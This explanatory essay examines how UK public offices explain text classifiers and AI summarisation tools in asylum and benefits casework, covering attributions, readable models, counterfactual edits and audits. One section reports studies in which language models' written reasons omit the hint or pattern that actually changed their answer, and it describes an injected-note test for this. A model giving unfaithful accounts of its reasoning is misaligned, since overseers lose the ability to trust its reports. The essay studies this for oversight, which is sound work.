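Marks are more useful for attacking a decision than for defending one. An irrelevant marked word gives a tribunal something specific to ask about. A relevant one, such as "arrested", shows at most that the classifier responded to a word that matters in asylum cases, and the official may still have misunderstood the arrest. Departments nevertheless have an incentive to use marks in defence of their decisions, since sensible-looking marks make a decision letter more persuasive. An official under pressure might also choose findings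 to match the marked words. The letter would then look well supported even though nobody had weighed the claim independently of the marks.

A decision letter would be safer if it separated what the system did from the reasons for the decision. One paragraph would say what the system did, for example that it recommended a closer look at the applicant's account. The letter would then give the reasons, stating the facts the official found, the evidence for them and the rule applied. The attributions would stay on file and be available on request, along with the settings that produced them.

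### A signature does not settle the matter

A department could argue that what the software did no longer matters once an official has read the file and signed the decision. A dispute over two Home Office tools for asylum casework tests that argument. Neither tool classifies claims, so there is no score for LIME or SHAP to explain, and an official signs the final decision. Asylum Case Summarisation uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to summarise interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search uses the same model in a chat interface where caseworkers search country policy documents.

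Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that the Home Office's AI tools write the text a caseworker reads before deciding, and can leave out important facts. Their briefing comes from the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, and SOAS University of London. They report that caseworkers don't have to check the output against the original material. The Home Office doesn't tell applicants that it uses AI in their cases, and applicants can't see or correct the summary of their interview. Neither tool has a published transparency record. In the pilots, 9% of the summaries were unusable, and 23% of caseworkers did not fully trust the tools' output. The Home Office still finished rolling out the search tool in July 2025 and extended the summaries in April 2026.

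This is one side's account. The Open Rights Group also published a legal opinion in March 2026 concluding that the tools are probably unlawful, but a legal opinion is not a court judgment. The 9% figure comes from a pilot, and the tool may have improved since. The figure is also a poor measure of the danger, because a caseworker can discard a summary they recognise as broken but is likely to miss a single omission in a fluent one.

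For example, an applicant says in an interview that her arrest was in March, then corrects this to May and explains that she had confused two calendars. The summary gives both dates but omits the explanation. The caseworker believes that the applicant "gave inconsistent dates" and signs a refusal for that reason. The refusal has the form of a proper reason because it cites a fact that bears on credibility, but it is defective because nobody considered her explanation.

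A classifier can influence an official in a similar way with far less text. A label such as "credibility concern" at the top of a file encourages the caseworker to look for contradictions, and the experiments on overreliance suggest that some would accept the label when they shouldn't. The SCHUFA judgment and the UK's test of meaningful involvement both concern what the person contributed, not just whether they signed. Whether they apply to summaries is less certain, because a summary doesn't recommend an outcome.

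A tribunal can ask the simpler question of whether the official checked each finding against the transcript or letter. If the decision gave a page number for each finding, the applicant could check them too. In the example, anyone who turned to the page with the two dates would also find the explanation.

### When an office wants to keep its criteria secret

Fraud work has the opposite problem, because a clear explanation may help dishonest people avoid detection. DWP is testing a machine-learning model that helps select Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claim is correct. The department says in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system, and that staff will always decide the selected cases. IBTimes UK does not say whether the model reads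 text.

Word-level explanations would make it hard to keep a model's list of phrases confidential. Suppose a model searches for 200 phrases and each selected claimant receives a letter listing the ten that mattered most. Twenty letters with no phrases in common would reveal the whole list. Real letters would overlap, but members of an online forum could collect hundreds of them. If the model were a logistic regression and the letters gave SHAP values in log-odds, they could also recover the weights. Claimants could then change their wording far more easily than they could change a bank balance or an address.

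If a dishonest claimant can escape selection by rewording a message, the original wording was weak evidence against the honest claimants who also used it. Many people selected for review have done nothing wrong. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited by IBTimes UK, found that only 21% of reviews identify payment errors. The group also says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. DWP puts the savings from the reviews at £1.7 billion, which is a serious argument for having them but doesn't show that every criterion has to be secret.

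The conflict is smaller if the office separates choosing claims for review from deciding their outcome. DWP may have good grounds for not saying why it chose a claim, but it has none for hiding why it reduced a payment, because by then the reason should be a fact that the review uncovered, such as undeclared earnings of £400 in May. The claimant can contest that figure without knowing anything about the model. If the official can't write the decision without mentioning the model's score, the office has used the score to decide the outcome, and keeping it confidential denies the claimant part of the reasons.

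But secrecy about selection means that a disabled claimant selected for review three times in two years can't find out whether her disability contributed, even if every review ends in her favour.

The Dun & Bradstreet judgment suggests a way to handle claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Fraud criteria are a different kind of secret, and the GDPR allows member states to restrict access rights for purposes such as social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. UK courts aren't bound by the judgment but may take it into account.

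A court with the power to examine material in private could order DWP to rerun the model on the disabled claimant's data with every reference to disability removed. The court could then tell her, without disclosing the other criteria, whether the selection would have changed. Her lawyer would not see the full results, so she would depend on the judge to notice that other data, such as frequent hospital appointments, could still act as a proxy for disability.

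## Other ways to let a reviewer check a classifier

A court can check whether references to a claimant's disability affect a model's output by removing them and rerunning the model, without using LIME or SHAP. Caseworkers and tribunals have other checks of this kind. Some can replace attributions, and others should be used alongside them.

### Models that a person can read

The simplest replacement is a classifier whose workings are open to inspection, as DWP's journal tool could be. Take an invented urgency classifier with a constant of −5 and three phrases:

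| Phrase | Weight |
|---|---|
| "nowhere to sleep" | +2.5 |
| "can't cope" | +2 |
| "thank you" | −1 |

A claimant writes, "I have nowhere to sleep from Friday and can't cope. Thank you for reading this." The log-odds are:

z = −5 + 2.5 + 2 − 1 = −1.5

That is a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or about 0.18. If the threshold is 0.2, the message gets no flag. A reviewer can use the list and a calculator to find out why. Without "thank you", the log-odds would be −0.5 and the score 0.38, so the message would have been flagged if the claimant had left those words out. LIME and SHAP would need many runs of the classifier to estimate what the list gives exactly, and the list also applies to future messages.

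Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An explanation that was completely faithful to a black box would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong for some cases. If it is wrong for a tenth of them, a reviewer can't tell whether the present case is one of those.

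People usually accept this because they believe that complex models are more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful variables. For example, US courts estimate the risk of reoffending with COMPAS, a proprietary system that needs more than 130 factors. A model with three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. Long forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If each factor had a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 factors would contain at least one mistake.

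Rudin suggests that offices should not use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A public body could put that requirement into a purchasing contract without waiting for a new law.

Research on public policy data mostly supports the claim about structured data. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2024) used school grades to predict which Danish applicants would finish their degrees. The AUC was 0.685 for logistic regression and 0.696 for a transformer. Letters are not structured data, however, and Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for raw data such as images and sound. In *Algorithmic Explainability*, Babic and Cohen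 (2023) also distrust explanations added afterwards, which they call "fool's gold". But they expect readable models to be less accurate in some cases and want offices to be open about that loss.

### What readable models lose on text

Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, compared twelve classifiers on 22 datasets. Language models beat the traditional methods by about 7 points on average, but the gap varied greatly. These are some of their macro-F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and count every class equally:

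| Texts | Average words | Logistic regression | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions (TREC) | 10 | 68.7 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
| Film-review sentences (SST2) | 19 | 79.1 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| University web pages (WebKB) | 209 | 71.4 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups) | 96 | 89.4 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| Scientific abstracts (WOS-5736) | 201 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 91.9 |

Logistic regression does well where texts are full of words typical of their subject, and badly where the meaning depends on how a few ordinary words combine. Sorting post by topic probably resembles the tasks in the last two rows. Finding a person at risk in a 20-word journal message is closer to the first two, so a readable model may lose the most accuracy where mistakes do the most harm. The benchmark can't show whether long letters are a special problem, because the language models received at most 256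 tokens of each text.

The results were closer on official documents. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, tested six classifiers on 16,000 US diplomatic cables. Logistic regression was right 86.3% of the time, BERT 89.1% and RoBERTa 85.9%. BERT's advantage over logistic regression was nearly all in precision. Its recall was only a quarter of a percentage point higher, so it found about 20 more of the 8,387 sensitive cables. An office that mainly fears missing a sensitive document would therefore lose almost nothing by using logistic regression, the readable model.

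The near tie did not hold for the later system in *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*, which used both the beginning and the end of each cable and raised recall from BERT's 86.7% to 92.0%. It would have found about 470 more sensitive cables than logistic regression did.

Logistic regression scored 99% on the raw text of the same cables, because many paragraphs began with markers such as "(C)" for confidential. After Zainab and colleagues removed the markers, accuracy fell to 86.3%. They then listed the 15 strongest words for each class and found no markers among them. This kind of inspection takes minutes and covers the whole classifier, but it could miss a marker ranked below the top 15. The listed words were generic English, so they don't establish that the classifier responds to sensitive content either.

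A linear model isn't necessarily readable. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), separate logistic regressions for six tasks were right 89.9% of the time, compared with 84.2% for a single fine-tuned transformer. The comparison gave logistic regression an advantage, because the researchers had not tuned the transformer on some of the tasks. But the regressions' inputs included fragments of two to five characters. A reviewer can make sense of a weight for "nowhere to sleep", but not of thousands of weights for fragments such as "evic" and "ctio".

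Weights are also hard to interpret when words tend to occur together. If "eviction" and "bailiffs" nearly always appear in the same texts, weights of 3 and 0 would give almost the same scores as weights of 1.5 each. A small change in the training data could determine which pair the classifier learns, so a weight of zero for "bailiffs" would not mean that bailiffs are irrelevant to urgency.

### Whether people benefit from reading the model

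Seeing a model's weights does not always help the people who use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Only some participants saw the model's weights, and those who saw the weights of a two-variable model were best at predicting its output.

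However, people who saw the weights were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, which were on apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The difference almost disappeared when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note that these apartments were unusual. They therefore suspect that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), compared readable models and black boxes on two public policy tasks with tabular data. People did not understand the readable models significantly better than the black boxes. When asked to name the most important variable in a decision tree, many chose the one at the top, whether or not it was right. Both kinds of model were about equally accurate on general measures, but the black boxes had higher precision among the top 25% of cases, which would matter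 most to an office that can act on only a quarter of its cases.

These participants had no reason to study a model for long, unlike an analyst or a lawyer preparing an appeal. An office could give the full list of weights to the people who audit or challenge the classifier, and use it in staff training, without printing it beside every message.

### The smallest edit that changes the label

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that gets a different label. For text, it is an edited letter, and the usual aim is to edit as little as possible. If f is the classifier's score and t the threshold, the software looks for the version x′ of a flagged letter x that has the fewest changed words and satisfies:

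f(x′) < t

The obvious method is to delete each word in turn, then each pair, then each group of three. A letter with 200 distinct words needs 200 runs for single words, 19,900 for pairs and about 1.3 million for groups of three. A greedy search, which repeatedly deletes the word whose removal lowers the score most, needs fewer runs but can miss a shorter edit. Software can also replace or insert words, which adds many more possible edits.

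Finding an edit that removes the flag may be slow, but the reviewer can check it in one run by submitting the edited letter and seeing whether the flag disappears. The result doesn't depend on a bandwidth or baseline, and the reviewer has no comparable way to confirm an attribution.

Edits also show how words combine to trigger a flag. For the classifier that needs either "eviction" or "homeless", SHAP gives each word a half. If a letter contains both words, the smallest edit that clears the flag deletes both. In "I do not feel safe", with a threshold of 0.5, deleting either "not" or "safe" clears the flag, so there are two smallest edits, each of one word. A complete list of smallest edits therefore shows whether either word is enough to trigger the flag or both are needed. A display that gives only one edit does not let a reviewer make this distinction.

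Greedy search has trouble when other words in a letter can support the same classification. Deleting "eviction" alone then leaves the score unchanged, as does deleting "Tuesday", so the score gives no basis for deleting "eviction" first. If a letter contains ten sufficient reasons, the smallest edit that changes the classification has to remove all ten and is hardly an explanation.

The edited letter may also be unrealistic. Deleting "sleep" leaves "I have nowhere to from Friday", which no claimant would write, so the classifier's score for it may mean little. Other edits leave a natural sentence but reverse the claimant's meaning, such as deleting "not" from "I do not feel safe".

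A natural edit can be worse than a clumsy one if an office sends it to the applicant. For example, a classifier might label a request for emergency housing "not urgent" when adding the words "my children" to the letter would have changed the label to "urgent". If the applicant has no children, telling them this amounts to advising them to lie.

The same edit prompts a reviewer to ask whether the housing rules give priority to families. If they do, the classifier's response to "my children" is at least defensible. An edit that leaves the facts alone is more revealing. If deleting "thank you" adds a flag, the label depended on politeness, because the claimant's circumstances have not changed. A caseworker can recognise that fault without statistics. Software should therefore separate edits that change the facts from edits that change only the wording, and a person who knows the case should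 check the separation.

Rudin raises a different objection, using loans as an example. One applicant might find it easier to reduce a debt and another to get a better-paid job, so the smallest change by the lender's measure may not be the easiest for the applicant. The easiest change to a letter is nearly always to its wording, so edits work well for testing a classifier but poorly as advice to claimants.

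### Explanations written by a language model

Most reviewers would rather have a sentence than a list of numbers or edits. In the document-sensitivity system, a small language model, Phi-3-mini-instruct, writes one from the evidence provided by key words, LIME and SHAP. The model also receives the document's text and assigned class, but it can't change the class. Each explanation takes hundreds of runs of the classifier, so the developers demonstrated the method on only ten documents. The explanations are untested, and the developers advise treating them as "diagnostic aids rather than a causal account".

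The main weakness is that the writing model is given the label it has to justify. The core classifier mislabeled 1,484 of 16,000 cables, often with a confidence above 0.9, and the writing model would produce fluent justifications for those labels too. An office can test this by giving the writing model the same letters with the opposite labels. If caseworkers can't tell which justifications were written for the classifier's actual labels, the justifications don't help them check those labels.

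The justification may also cite something that the classifier didn't use. The core classifier processes only the first and last 256 tokens of a document, but the writing model receives the document's text. For a long letter, the writing model could cite a paragraph in the middle that didn't affect the core classifier's result. A component that covers the whole document could overrule the core classifier for only 289 of the 16,000 cables.

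Many offices will instead ask one large language model for both the label and the reason. That removes the mismatch between two models, but the stated reason can still differ from what led to the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the right option was always A. The models chose A more often on new questions and almost never mentioned the pattern in their written reasons. In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models by adding hints to questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both tests used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the rates may have changed, and neither test used casework.

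An office can run a similar test on its own system. It could add "A colleague has already marked this as routine" to the top of 200 letters, select the letters whose label changes, and count how many of the written reasons for those letters mention the note. If 40 labels change and only 10 of the reasons mention the note, the reasons are a poor guide to what influences the labels.

Quotations are the easiest part of a written explanation to verify. Software can confirm that the quoted words are in the letter, and a caseworker can then check them in context, just as they would check a marked sentence.

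### Checks that need more than one case

A reviewer cannot learn from any of these explanations how often the classifier is wrong. A caseworker who knows that about 15 of every 100 flags are right will treat a flag differently from one who knows that 90 are, even if the marked words are identical. The score alone is a weak substitute for the error rate, because a classifier can be confident and wrong, as happened with the diplomatic cables.

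Error rates for everyone together can hide a problem for one group. DWP lists non-standard spelling as a risk for its journal tool. Suppose that 1,000 urgent messages include 200 with many spelling mistakes:

| | Urgent messages | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly standard spelling | 800 | 680 | 85% |
| Many spelling mistakes | 200 | 116 | 58% |
| All | 1,000 | 796 | 79.6% |

The overall figure nearly matches the recall that DWP published, but people who struggle with written English would face longer waits far more often. LIME and SHAP probably wouldn't reveal this, because they give no weight to a misspelled phrase that the tool doesn't recognise.

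Whether a classifier appears fair also depends on the measure used. Nielsen and colleagues compared how well their models ranked applicants within different groups, using the area between the groups' curves. On that measure, the models were mostly about as fair as the existing admission criteria. But error rates differed for nearly all the groups they compared, generally to the detriment of historically disadvantaged applicants, although the bias by sex was against men. A reviewer should therefore ask for each group's error rates at the threshold the office uses.

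To find missed cases, staff have to read unflagged messages. DWP monitors accuracy and precision on a dashboard, but staff can learn little about missed cases from either figure. If they read n unflagged messages and find no urgent ones, the true rate among all unflagged messages could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 3,000 messages, that upper limit is 1 in 1,000, or about 1,950 missed messages among the 1.95 million unflagged ones in the invented month used earlier.

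An office can find more of the urgent messages that the classifier missed by reading those that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 40,000 messages fall in that range and contain 1,000 of the month's 2,030 missed urgent ones. Reading 1,000 of them would find about 25, while a random sample of the same size would find about one. The office still needs the random sample, because an urgent message with unfamiliar wording may score close to zero.

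A caseworker can also read the letter before seeing the flag. In one of the apartment experiments, people estimated the price first and then saw the model. Those who saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than similar participants in the earlier experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer estimating first only as a possible explanation, since they were comparing separate experiments.

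To limit the extra time this takes, the software could hide the flag for only one message in 50, until the caseworker has recorded a judgement. Senior staff would later identify the wrong flags. If caseworkers call 10% of the wrongly flagged messages urgent when the flag is hidden and 30% when it is visible, the 20-point difference measures overreliance in the office's real work. A tribunal, which has one case and more time, can always read the letter first.

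### What should accompany an attribution

The UK guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute published in May 2020, asks for much more than an account of a score. Leslie and Briggs (2021), in a workbook also called *Explaining decisions made with AI*, summarise its six types of explanation:

| Type | Question it answers | What an attribution adds |
|---|---|---|
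| Rationale | Why did the system and the official reach this result? | Part of the answer about the system |
| Data | Which data did the office use, and how? | Some words that affected the score |
| Responsibility | Who runs the system, and who can review the decision? | Nothing |
| Fairness | Has the office treated this person equitably? | At most a clue |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable is the system? | Nothing |
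| Impact | How might it affect this person and others? | Nothing |

Each type covers both the process behind the system and the outcome in a particular case. When a person makes the decision with a system's help, the guidance also calls for an explanation of how and why they reached it. The guidance isn't a statutory code and predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but its questions still apply to any office that shows its staff marked words.

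Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 checklist covers the technical side. It requires a record of the settings and evidence that the explanation depends on the model. One test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and explains the same document again. If the marks hardly change, they don't reflect what the model learned. An office that can't access the weights should ask its supplier for the result. The checklist also requires at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, along with a list of known weaknesses in the setting.

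That account should also cover the design of the display. A screen that hides negative or small attributions may leave out words that lowered the label's score. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causal claims about the world. A caption could prevent some misreadings by stating that the marked words affected the score in tests on altered copies of the letter but are not the reasons for the decision.

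A caseworker with a few minutes per letter can't use all this information. The screen should show how many flags in 100 are right, the caption, a link from each mark to the full paragraph, and the button for rescoring the letter without a marked passage. Error rates by group, test results and settings can stay on file, as long as a tribunal or a claimant's representative can get them without already knowing what to ask for.
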